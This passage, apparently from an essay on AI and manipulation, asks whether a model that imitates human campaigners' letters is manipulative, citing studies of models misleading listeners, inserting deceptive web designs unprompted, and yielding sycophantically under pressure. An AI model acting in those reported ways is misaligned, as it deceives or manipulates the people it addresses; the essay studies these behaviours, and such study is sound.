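| The builders retrain the systems, with the same human texts | New letters | New letters | Same letters |
| Human campaigners also write new texts | New letters | New letters | New letters |

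Only retraining with the same human texts distinguishes the imitator from the other systems. This seems the fairest comparison for premise B, because it covers every decision the system's builders make and excludes those campaigners made earlier for their own reasons. When campaigners change their letters, the imitator's output changes to match, whatever the cause. It would match just as closely if the cause were a new law restricting what councils could promise.

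However, the imitator passes only if its builders also ignore residents' reactions. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeatedly retraining a recommender system and adjusting its settings might push it towards manipulative strategies that succeed in the long run, even if each round of training optimizes only short-term metrics. Similarly, a contractor who trained five imitators and kept the one residents found most convincing would have put their reactions back into the process.

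### Two further advantages, and how far they hold

Imitation might also do less harm than optimization, whether or not premise B is true. One possible advantage is that an imitator doesn't test messages on people to find their weak points. A system rewarded for changing each resident's mind could run such tests and discover that one man gives way when reminded of his late wife and that his neighbour gives way at any mention of bailiffs.

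An imitator can still adapt to a person without running trials. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a hypothetical base model, trained only to predict the next word, that is instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer has told it that he knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another that she knows its age but not its mileage. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model should deceive the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. Nobody has rewarded it for doing this. It is predicting what a human dealer would say, and such a dealer would exploit whatever each buyer didn't know.

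Real chatbots adapt to people, as the car dealer does in the thought experiment. Krook describes them as recognising a user's emotional state and mirroring it, which creates a kind of bond. This is rather weak evidence about a pure imitator, since commercial chatbots have usually had other training. Still, a model that predicts human conversation well would have to learn some of this mirroring, because people respond to each other's moods.

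So the advantage is real for a printed letter that goes to every household, because the imitator knows nothing about the individual readers. It is smaller in conversation, where the imitator will not discover a weakness that no human would notice but may well exploit one that the person reveals. The imitator could also talk to every household in town on the same evening, which no canvasser can do. But auditors can catch it fairly easily. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, someone can expose the dealer's deception by playing one buyer in one conversation and the other buyer in the next.

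The other possible advantage is that an imitator stays close to tactics that people already know. Optimization could find a new trick that residents have had no chance to learn to resist. An imitator will rarely produce one, because its training makes it unlikely to write a letter that no human would write.

One can put a number on "rarely". Take the set of all letters that no campaigner would write, and suppose the imitator's average loss per letter is higher than the lowest possible loss by an amount $\varepsilon$. Then the probability that the imitator writes a letter from that set is at most

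$$1 - e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the limit is about 5 per cent. But losses add up over a letter, so an imitator that is worse than perfect by only 0.01 on each of 300 words has $\varepsilon = 3$. The limit is then 95 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing. In practice most of the imitator's mistakes would probably be clumsy sentences rather than clever new tricks, because nothing in the training steers its mistakes towards whatever persuades.

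Recognising a familiar tactic may not help someone resist it, as it did not help Janice resist her father's guilt trip. A tactic can also be common among people who argue for a living but unknown to the people they argue with. Human text includes text written by fraudsters, and an imitator trained on it could use their methods on residents who have never met a fraudster.

Familiar tactics should be easier for an auditor to list, but the same words can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) notes that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation, so an auditor who only checks for phrases will often misjudge them. Together, the two advantages give a council some reason to prefer an imitator for a printed letter, but little reason to trust one in doorstep conversations.

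### The aims of the imitated writer

The campaigners whose letters an imitator copies chose their words to change minds. If predicting the campaigners well requires modelling their aims, then an aim to persuade may shape the imitator's words too, and premise B looks much less secure.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models model writers to some extent. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something that will serve those desires, and writes text to carry it out. The language model receives only the text. But the person who wrote the first half of a letter usually wrote the second half with the same beliefs and aims, so a model that can infer them from the first half will predict the second half better. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce a model that infers aims.

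Andreas demonstrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each a string of ten statements. One type of author believed one set of statements, another type believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small language model on the articles without any information about who wrote them. The articles it generated were split almost evenly among the three types. A simple statistical test could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, 89 per cent of its output consisted of that type's statements.

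Experiments with real text provide similar evidence. Andreas reviews a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the model never saw the star ratings, it developed a single internal unit that tracked whether a reviewer was praising or condemning the product. The unit predicted simplified ratings with 92 per cent accuracy, and the researchers could make the model write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing the unit's value. In another experiment, researchers asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were true. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

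None of these experiments tested for an aim to persuade. The closest intention they tested for was to praise a product, which a reviewer can have without caring whether anyone buys it. Andreas stresses that the models represented only limited aspects of belief and intention, and Carroll and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the whole interpretation. But the models were small or early by the standards of 2026, so these results probably understate what a current model can infer about a writer.

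Suppose an imitator does infer aims. After it writes that any decent neighbour will back the charge, its internal state represents an author who wants to shame people, and it continues in the same way. A defender could reply that this is only role-play. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator (the language model plus the procedure for drawing words from it) from the characters it plays. On their account, a character can at least appear to have goals, but the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

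They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object doesn't settle on one. It only keeps its answers consistent with each other, and if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. An imitator's aims could work similarly. A human campaigner decides to shame the neighbours and then looks for the words, whereas an imitator may draw a shaming phrase by chance, after which the most plausible continuation is one by an author who is trying to shame.

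That may be a good description of the model, but it does little to help the residents, who receive the character's letter whether or not anything is behind the character. Shanahan and colleagues likewise write that a user whom a chatbot has tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role.

Defenders have a better argument in how an imitator uses the aim it models. It treats that aim as evidence about which word comes next, whereas the letter-picking system always picks the letter with the largest predicted shift. If campaigners who try to shame people usually do it clumsily, the imitator will be clumsy too, even when a more effective shaming sentence is available.

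The counterfactual test is fairer if the imitator is told about the change. Kenton and colleagues check whether a system adapts once it is aware of a change, and they note that people can be made aware simply by telling them. A contractor can do the same for an imitator by adding to its description of the situation that residents are tired of hearing about the flood. The letter would probably change, because campaigners who know this stop writing about the flood. This shows both the strength and the limit of the defence, since an imitator of shrewd campaigners does adapt to its audience, roughly as far as they would.

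The imitator need not go further than the campaigners it imitates would. Suppose the description adds that residents will believe any figure in bold type, true or false. The letter-picking system will send a letter full of invented figures in bold if its reward model has learned that residents believe them. The imitator will invent figures about as often as campaigners in that position would, which depends on their scruples as well as their skill.

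Premise B is therefore true of how the imitator trains but only partly true of how it writes. The better it imitates a calculating campaigner, the more its words depend on the campaigner's calculations about readers. The imitator's defenders can still say that its letter is no more manipulative in origin than the campaigner's own would be. This is weaker than their original claim, and it will satisfy people who accept ordinary campaigning but not those who think campaigners manipulate whenever they choose words for effect.

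### Phrases that survived because they worked

An imitator that modelled nobody's aims could still reproduce phrases that are in use because they persuade people. Suppose fundraisers found years ago that people gave more readily when a letter compared the cost with a daily cup of coffee. Other writers copied the comparison, many without knowing why it was first used, until it became common in letters about all kinds of charges. If the imitator writes that a water charge costs less than a cup of coffee a day, it does so because such letters often contain the phrase, and they contain it because it once worked.

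The objection is more serious for anyone who accepts Klenk's suggestion that an influence can have a purpose through its function, without anyone intending it. The heart's function is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and passed on the trait. A phrase could have the function of persuading for a similar reason, if writers kept the phrases that persuaded and dropped the rest. It can keep that function when someone copies it without understanding it, just as a clause from an old contract can still work in a new one when the clerk who copied it didn't understand it.

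The comparison with hearts overstates how strong the selection was. A campaign that sends out one letter learns very little about any single phrase, because the weather, the news and its opponents' mistakes also affect the result. A system that scores several hundred drafts provides far more information in an afternoon. Phrases also survive for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Klenk discusses research suggesting that people often share fake news to show which group they belong to. A campaign slogan may likewise last because using it marks the writer as loyal.

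An inherited function can also become outdated. If residents came to resent the coffee comparison, a letter-picking system would drop it as soon as its reward model reflected the change. The imitator would keep using it until campaigners stopped and someone trained the imitator on their newer letters. By then, some of its phrases would be conventions that no longer served their original purpose.

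Good arguments also survive because they persuade people. Suppose campaigners have learned to explain what a treatment works removes from the water because residents who understand this tend to accept the charge. That explanation then has the same sort of history as the coffee phrase. A critic who condemns every phrase with that history has to condemn sound arguments for having convinced people. To condemn only some of them, the critic has to show that they worked by misleading or pressuring people, which is a criticism of the phrases themselves. That criticism applies to anyone who repeats them, whether an imitator or a campaigner.

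### Indifference to reasons

Premise A deals with only half of the original objection, which was that the letter-picking system picks letters for their effect *and not for the reasons they give*. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in ignoring reasons can accept the whole case for imitation and still object, because an imitator is no more guided by good reasons than an optimizer is.

If the facts were different and the engineer's report found that the treatment works were unnecessary, but the human texts and the residents' reactions stayed the same, a writer guided by reasons would stop arguing for the charge. The letter-picking system would send the same letter, since residents who had not read the report would react to the letter as before. The imitator would also write the same letter, unless someone included the report in its instructions. It would then treat the report the way campaigners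 usually treat reports that weaken their case.

Aristotle made a similar complaint about the teaching of argument. At the end of *Sophistical Refutations*, he writes that Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, and paid teachers of debate like him gave their pupils speeches to memorise. They passed on "not the art but its products", like someone who promises to teach people how to prevent sore feet and then hands them several kinds of shoes. Aristotle grants that the shoes would help. A pupil who recites a memorised speech has not chosen any of its words for their effect on a particular jury, but he also cannot tell whether its reasons fit the case. An imitator can at least write a new letter for a new situation, but its training formula does not measure whether the reasons in the letter are good.

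Whether the imitator is manipulative on the indifference view depends on whether one considers it alone or together with the council that uses it. On that view, influence is manipulative when it aims at some goal and the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means. In early 2024, Klenk contrasted chatbots that only predicted text with possible future systems tuned to influence people, and treated the tuned systems as the clearer case of manipulation by a machine. A text predictor alone may not meet the first condition, because it isn't aiming at any effect on residents. But the council sends the letter to win support, and it gets the wording from what campaigners tend to write. Taken together, the council and its imitator seem to meet both conditions, and the imitated letter is as manipulative as the selected one.

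Klenk also links this indifference to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, and treats bullshit as one kind of manipulation. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way and may say something true. Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes this passage while discussing an article that applies the idea to chatbots. The argument for applying it is that chatbots' text looks like a sincere attempt to inform, although their makers designed them to produce plausible text, not to track the truth.

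The description partly fits the council's imitator, because its letter reads as though someone had weighed the arguments and come to support the charge, and there may be no such person. But the imitator doesn't try to deceive anyone about this, so if Frankfurt's condition applies at all, it applies to the council. Officers misrepresent a good deal if they asked for a letter and posted it unread, but very little if they have read the engineer's report, support the charge and checked the letter against the report.

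Without such distinctions, the indifference view is too broad. Klenk acknowledges a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative, which would make the view useless for separating legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. On this view, an imitator trained on leaflets in which water engineers patiently explain their work would be as manipulative as one trained on attack advertisements, since neither system itself aims to reveal reasons.

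This verdict is hard to reconcile with the two previous objections. According to them, an imitator can inherit human writers' aims and the functions of their phrases. It should then also be able to inherit their concern for reasons. Suppose engineers put the cost of the treatment works first in their leaflets because it matters most to the decision. An imitator of those leaflets will put the cost first because the engineers did, so their concern for readers' reasons partly explains its wording. A critic who counts inherited persuasion against an imitator should, in fairness, also count this inherited explanation in its favour.

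If so, whether imitation is manipulative on the indifference view depends on the demonstrators and on why the council chose them. If the council collects letters from winning campaigns because they won, it has chosen its demonstrators for their effect, and that effect indirectly explains the imitator's wording too. A council might instead collect letters because residents who had studied the full facts judged them fair and complete, in which case it has chosen them for how well they reveal reasons.

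Klenk proposes a check that could help tell the two apart by comparing a system's output with what someone would have written to reveal reasons to that reader. A letter that opens with Mill Lane would do badly, because the charge would not replace the burst main. The check is imperfect, since a difference between the two letters could come from incompetence as well as indifference. It also requires someone who knows which reasons matter, and an imitator cannot supply that person.

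The doctor who copies other doctors is in much the same position. If she copies the colleagues whose patients recover best, she is choosing with her patient's health in mind, even though she has not reasoned through the case herself. She still has to notice when a patient is unlike any of theirs.

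## Manipulative habits in human argument and what models copy from them

If an imitator picks up its demonstrators' concern for reasons as well as their tricks, its letters will be about as fair as the writing it learned from. Researchers have annotated much human persuasion, but they rarely ask whether a text is manipulative, because that requires choosing a definition first. They usually count specific features that an annotator can identify, such as name-calling, appeals to fear, or promises to match a donation.

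### Propaganda techniques in the news

Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, built an unusually detailed collection of this kind. Professional annotators read 451 articles from 48 news outlets and marked every passage that used one of 18 propaganda techniques, finding 7,485 passages across 21,230 sentences. Because some sentences contain several, the share of sentences with at least one is lower than those totals suggest, about 24 per cent in the articles set aside for testing.

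Loaded language and name-calling make up just over half of the marked passages. Errors of argument are much rarer, with 48 red herrings (irrelevant distractions) and 15 straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's view). A model imitating these articles would mainly pick up their loaded words and insulting labels.

The sample was deliberately slanted, with 372 of the 451 articles coming from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check lists as propagandistic. The figure of a quarter of all sentences therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary newspapers use these techniques, let alone people writing to their neighbours about a water charge.

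The labels also match philosophical accounts of manipulation rather poorly. "Doubt" covers a candidate who asks whether an opponent is ready to be mayor, which is a fair question to ask of any candidate. A warning that untreated water can make children ill might count as an appeal to fear, but on Noggle's trickery account it is manipulative only if the fear is out of proportion to the danger.

Some manipulation gets no label. Da San Martino and colleagues left card stacking, the selective use of facts, out of their scheme because annotators would have needed outside sources to spot it. The letter that opens with the flood on Mill Lane has this fault, and an annotator with only the letter could not know that the charge would leave the burst main unrepaired.

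Labels also don't show why a writer chose the words. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which reports a research contest on a corpus with the same 18 techniques, acknowledges that intent is hard to prove and analyses the language instead. Baron's and Klenk's accounts depend on how someone chose the means, so this analysis leaves out what is central to them. The annotation instructions in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), from a later contest, encourage annotators to mark the smallest piece of text that shows a technique, even a single word such as "stupid". This method is good for finding insults but bad for finding a letter that misleads through its choice of topics even though every sentence is fine.

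Trained annotators often disagreed even on wording. In the first round, agreement was 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In most disagreements, one annotator had marked a passage that the other had not, and after discussion the teams kept only 53 per cent of these passages.

### Forums and donation appeals

Online forums show how people argue when they aren't paid to. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) studied ad hominem attacks, which target the person arguing instead of the argument. *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (2022) summarises such work on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Researchers examined attacks in isolation, as direct replies to a post and as part of a longer exchange. A later team identified the types of fallacy involved.

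An insult is usually a bad argument, but it is a poor example of manipulation because it is open and tends to make its target hold their view more firmly. Some personal attacks even give good reasons. For example, if a councillor who proposed a water charge owns shares in the contractor, residents ought to know.

ChangeMyView is also useful because its users record when an argument works. Someone posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites others to challenge it. *Winning Arguments* (2016) describes how a poster who is persuaded replies with a delta symbol and explains how and why the view changed. The forum began in 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

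A delta shows that a reply succeeded, but not why. A poster who doesn't check the evidence can award one for a misleading statistic as easily as for a sound study. *Change My View?* (2026) adds that the mark is all or nothing, that it depends on one person's judgement, and that the forum attracts people who already want a good-faith debate. The change can be a complete reversal, a revised position or only an admission that the other side has a point.

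The closest match to the council's letter is the set of conversations in *Persuasion for Good* (2019). Wang, Shi and colleagues paired online workers and asked one worker in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations and annotated 300 of them for ten persuasion strategies.

The persuaders wrote 4,313 sentences in those 300 conversations, and 40 per cent of the sentences used no strategy. The most common strategy, used in 18 per cent of sentences, was establishing the charity's credibility. Appeals to emotion, which include attempts to make the other person feel guilty or angry, made up about 5 per cent. Another 3 per cent used the foot-in-the-door technique of making a small request first so that a larger one becomes harder to refuse.

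These rates are modest, but the other strategies aren't free of manipulation either. In one of the two sample sentences for "logical appeal", the persuader tells the other person to feel proud of the decision they have made. "Self-modeling" covers promises such as "I will match your donation", whether or not the persuader kept them. In the whole collection, 593 of the 1,017 persuaders gave nothing, so some of those promises may well have been false.

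The persuaders had also received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, so the rates partly reflect the instructions. Of all the tactics, including the pushier ones, only practical information about how to donate was significantly associated with giving. Wang and colleagues point out that people who had already decided to give may have asked how to do it.

### Text that readers had already selected

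A contractor looking for examples of persuasion will often find examples of *successful* persuasion. Suppose people write letter $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and it wins over a reader with probability $q(x)$. If the contractor keeps only the successes, the share of letter $x$ among them is

$$p_{\text{win}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,q(y)}.$$

Suppose 30 per cent of campaign letters open by describing a flood and win over six readers in a hundred, while the others win over two in a hundred. Flood letters then make up 56 per cent of the successful letters. An imitator trained only on successful letters would open with a flood almost twice as often as real campaigners do. Its training objective would still have no term for readers' reactions, which affected only the selection of letters before training.

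An especially large collection of this sort comes from Twitter. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singh and colleagues searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs by the same author that were close in time and similar in meaning but had very different numbers of likes. The researchers then had a larger model explain why the more popular tweet in each pair had done better, and trained a small model on those explanations.

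Because the author and the message are nearly the same within a pair, the difference in likes is better evidence of the wording's effect than a raw count would be. Likes are still weak evidence of persuasion, since people tend to like what they already agree with. But even a model trained only to predict the next word in such material learns which phrasing pleased a crowd.

Selection also affects collections that nobody has sorted by results. Advertisers drop versions of an advertisement that test badly, so a contractor who gathers published advertisements gets mostly the survivors. Popular posts are similarly overrepresented, and a slogan that people have copied a thousand times counts a thousand times in training unless someone removes the duplicates.

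How much this matters depends on who did the selecting. ChangeMyView's posters asked for counterarguments and had to explain what changed their minds. Replies that persuaded them went through a kind of optimization, but for an audience that was at least trying to respond to reasons, unlike Twitter users scrolling past promotions. A contractor who wants an imitator with no trace of optimization should avoid both sources, while one who mainly wants good arguments might reasonably use the replies that changed posters' minds but not the tweets selected by likes.

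The contractor should also check what a dataset was built for, because the same human arguments can be used to train a model to imitate them or to optimize its persuasiveness. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned human debates, including ChangeMyView discussions, into reinforcement learning exercises that rewarded a model for shifting a simulated reader's opinion.

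### From copied falsehoods to misled listeners

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are common in the text it learned from. Their test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Larger models of the time tended to do worse on it, which would make sense if they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

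TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have moved from identifying false statements to measuring what listeners come to believe. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to score deception in a conversation. One, adapted partly from TruthfulQA, counts false statements. Another, belief misalignment, measures how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are at the end than at the start. Across four tasks, belief misalignment correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for counting falsehoods.

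Belief misalignment is clearly a better measure of manipulation than a count of falsehoods, since the Mill Lane letter contains none. But measuring it requires a list of true facts to compare with the listener's beliefs, and in a public controversy people often disagree about what belongs on the list.

### Deceptive designs that nobody asked for

Web pages provide some of the clearest evidence that models produce manipulative material without being asked to. Designers use the terms "dark patterns" and "deceptive designs" for tricks such as hidden charges and hard-to-find cancel buttons. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to make pages for an online shop, with goals such as increasing purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Every page contained at least one deceptive design, and ChatGPT gave no warning about them.

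Those participants had asked for more sales. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) also tested models that were given no such goal. They had four models write 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as search panels, deal banners and membership forms, and checked each part by hand. With no goal stated, 52.5 per cent contained a deceptive design. Telling the models to serve business interests such as revenue raised this to 68.3 per cent. Telling them to make the page clear and easy to use lowered it only to 46.7 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

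The rate of deceptive designs depended heavily on what the models were building. All 72 deal banners contained one, but only about 6 per cent of search panels did. Membership cancellation forms were among the worst. One warned that customers who left might not get their promotional price back if they returned.

Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of about 11,000 human-made shopping sites and found that the mix of tricks was very different. This casts doubt on the idea that the models copied these tricks from real shops, even though the instructions asked for components that closely resembled a real shopping site.

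| Type of deceptive design | Share in model-written components | Share on human-made sites |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference (visual emphasis or missing information that steers the user) | 63.2% | 5.6% |
| Forced action (such as compulsory registration) | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Social engineering (such as false urgency or guilt) | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Obstruction (making it hard to back out) | 3.4% | 1.7% |
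| Sneaking (hiding or delaying information) | 3.4% | 1.4% |

A model that faithfully imitated those sites would mostly have written messages about low stock and other customers' purchases. The method explains part of the gap, since such messages fit more naturally on whole pages than on isolated components. Chen and colleagues' annotators also read the models' explanations of their designs and counted uses of colour meant to prompt an emotion, such as a red button to suggest urgency. Such uses made up about a fifth of their findings, and many people would consider them ordinary design.

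The cause is also unclear because all four models were assistants. They may have learned to write loud sales banners by copying human text, or because people who asked for banners rewarded loud ones. To separate these explanations, researchers have to look at models trained only to imitate human text.

### Models that have only learned to predict text

Abdulhai and colleagues tested two base models from the Llama family, which had learned only to predict text, and the assistant versions of both. In some tasks, the model had to persuade a listener, played by another language model, to view a house, eat more healthily or give to charity. In another, it had to bargain over a set of items. Nobody told the models to deceive. The table gives their belief misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more misleading.

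| Task | 8B base | 8B assistant | 70B base | 70B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Both base models misled the listener more than their assistant versions did when asking for donations or giving nutrition advice, and less when trying to get the listener to view a house. So a model can mislead people without having been rewarded for approval, and later training can raise or lower the rate. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the base models may have been too clumsy to deceive strategically in the house task. Clumsiness could also explain some of their high scores in the other two tasks, because a model that muddles the facts also leaves its listener with false beliefs.

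More recent evidence concerns sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. It differs from manipulation because the model yields to the user instead of influencing them. It is relevant here because people usually blame it on training for approval, and researchers have now tested that explanation on models that had not yet been trained that way.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. In one test, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supplied the model's first verdict, that this was wrong, and then had the user say they were fairly confident it was acceptable. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after this objection than after a neutral remark.

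In most of the models, this yielding appeared before the final stages of training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of abandoning a verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after developers added instruction-style text to the training data. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Both increases happened while the models were being trained only to imitate text. Between the base model and the released version, the probability typically changed by 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

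Two other papers have similar findings. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions across four model families and three kinds of pressure, and the base models gave way at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In one, a Qwen base model gave way 92 per cent of the time and its assistant version 38 per cent. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched a Llama model for the components that make it agree with a wrong claim. The ten most influential had almost the same effect before and after assistant training.

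The evidence is mixed. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that base models held their position more consistently than assistants when a user disagreed in a debate, and that most base models resisted unethical views better. However, the base models tended to repeat the same output turn after turn in the debates, which can look like firmness.

These results make it hard to blame bad habits on approval training alone, but they don't show that the habits came from human arguers. Developers often fine-tune models on answers written by existing assistants, and recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output. So a model that only copies may be copying systems that were rewarded for pleasing people. A council that wants an imitator of *human* campaigners would have to check where each text came from as well as how good it is.

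### Choosing better demonstrators

One remedy is to train the imitator only on fair letters. Abdulhai and colleagues found that filtering the examples made a fine-tuned model less misleading, but it is hard to decide which letters are fair.

Da San Martino and colleagues considered using ordinary online workers as annotators, but early trials showed that the average annotator was unlikely to recognise propaganda that matched their own beliefs. Council officers who support the water charge would have the same difficulty when sorting letters in favour of it. People who commission a text may be no better at noticing manipulation. Krauß and colleagues report that only four of their participants expressed concern about the designs ChatGPT had given them.

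Professional annotators do better but take time. Those who worked on the propaganda articles spent 395 hours on 451 articles, nearly an hour each. A contractor could perhaps have a few thousand letters annotated this way, but not the enormous body of text used to train the underlying language model.

An automatic filter is much cheaper. Da San Martino and colleagues' best sentence detector from 2019 would have cut the share of propaganda in their test articles from 24 to about 12 per cent, while also removing about 13 per cent of the harmless sentences. Today's models can very probably do better. But a filter trained on human labels will miss what those labels leave out, including card stacking.

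These gaps cause a further problem when people use the same filter to check the model's output. Suppose that of every 100 letters, 80 are fair, 10 shame the reader and 10 mislead by leaving something out. A filter that catches nine of the shaming letters but only one of the misleading ones leaves 90 letters, of which 10 are still manipulative. A model that imitates those 90 letters would write manipulative ones about 11 per cent of the time. An auditor who ran the same filter over its output would flag only 2 per cent of the letters, because nearly all the manipulative ones would be the misleading kind, which the filter usually misses.

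The judges could catch more omissions by checking each letter against the engineer's report. This works for letters about the council's own water charge, but a letter about a bridge in another town would need another report and someone willing to read it, so the collection of carefully judged letters would be small. An imitator with few good examples would have to rely more on what it had learned from everything else.

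A model that imitates only honest people can still be dishonest, because some sentences are true only when a person writes them. In a sample sentence from the donation conversations, one writer says that they and their brother replaced birthday gifts with donations. That may be true of the writer, but the same sentence would be false coming from a model, which has no brother.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) estimated how common such sentences are by asking people which remarks a machine could truthfully make. Raters judged that a machine could not truthfully make about 10 per cent of the persuaders' remarks in the donation conversations and about 20 per cent of the remarks from Reddit. The figure was about a third for a chatbot trained on similar conversations. These estimates rest on roughly 100 remarks from each source, and the raters often gave unclear explanations.

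A false claim of this sort can persuade people. "I pay this charge too, and I barely notice it" reassures a reader because it appears to come from a neighbour with a water bill. Judging the writers' honesty would not remove the sentence, because it may have been true of the person who wrote it. Someone has to check whether each text would still be true if the imitator had written it, or a council officer has to sign the letter and confirm that all of it is true of them.

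### The average arguer, a million times over

Suppose the filtering only partly succeeds, and the imitator is exactly as manipulative as the average human arguer. Its defenders could say this is good enough. If it replaces human campaigners and writes the same number of letters, residents receive no more manipulation than before.

One weakness in this defence is the word "average", because an imitator learns from texts and so gives more weight to whoever wrote the most. In the propaganda collection, one outlet, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 of the 451 articles. A model trained on it would write in that outlet's manner almost 30 per cent of the time, though 47 other outlets contributed. Prolific campaigners would similarly have more influence over the council's imitator, and there is little reason to think that they are the most scrupulous.

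The number of letters will also probably rise, because an imitator's letters cost almost nothing. Suppose one letter in ten is manipulative. A household that gets one letter a year has a 10 per cent chance of receiving a manipulative one. If the council starts sending 20 different letters a year, each written for that household, the chance of receiving at least one manipulative letter rises to 88 per cent, even though the imitator is no more manipulative per letter than the campaigners were.

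An audit that reported only the average rate of manipulation would also miss where the manipulation falls. Huang and Cai found that models with similar overall rates of yielding yielded on different questions, even when they shared a base model. An imitator could similarly match campaigners' overall rate of manipulation while putting most of its pressure into letters to people in debt.

Scale has advantages too. An auditor can ask an imitator for ten thousand letters on the same subject, which no campaigner would agree to write, and a developer who finds a fault can correct it for every household at once. But this ease of correction weakens the appeal to the average, because a known fault is hard to excuse as merely human when fixing it is far easier than retraining thousands of campaigners.

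The standard an imitator has to meet also depends on who sends its letters. Readers of a party's election leaflet expect one-sided argument, so a party could reasonably compare its imitator with ordinary campaigners, provided it sent about as many leaflets as they would. Residents can expect more of the council. If an officer had written the Mill Lane letter, the council could not defend it by saying that campaigners mislead people just as often. It would be fairer to compare the council's imitator with an officer who has read the engineer's report and has to answer residents' questions about the letter at the next public meeting.

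## How choosing among imitated drafts brings optimization back

An officer who has to defend a letter at a public meeting will rarely send the first draft. She will probably ask the imitator for a dozen and pick one. Each draft is still what a campaigner would probably have written, so premise B is as true of the drafts as before. But she may have picked hers because it looked likely to change the most minds, and by premise A that is enough for the manipulation objection to apply. The effect of picking depends on how many drafts she has and what she looks for in them.

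### The arithmetic of best-of-n sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the imitator writes letter $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the letter's score. Let $F(s)$ be the share of the imitator's drafts that score below $s$. Assume for now that no two letters tie.

Best-of-n sampling sends letter $x$ if one of the $n$ drafts is $x$ and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Any of the $n$ drafts could be $x$, which gives $n\,p(x)$, and each of the others scores lower with probability $F(s(x))$. Multiplying these together gives

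$$p_n(x) = n\,F(s(x))^{\,n-1}\,p(x).$$

Selection multiplies a letter's probability by the factor in front of $p(x)$. With 12 drafts, this factor is 0.006 for a letter with a median score, which makes such a letter about 170 times rarer. It is 3.8 for a letter that scores higher than 90 per cent of the imitator's drafts and 10.7 for one that scores higher than 99 per cent. Letters below roughly the 80th percentile become rarer, and the rest become more common.

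Since $F$ is at most 1, the factor is at most $n$, so no letter or kind of letter can become more than $n$ times as common as it was in the imitator's own output. This limit holds even when scores tie. A manipulative letter can be sent only if at least one draft is manipulative, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the base rate, whatever the score measures.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measured the mismatch between imitator and humans earlier, can also measure the total change. Here it is the average, over the letters sent, of the logarithm of that factor:

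$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \,\|\, p) = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln F] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

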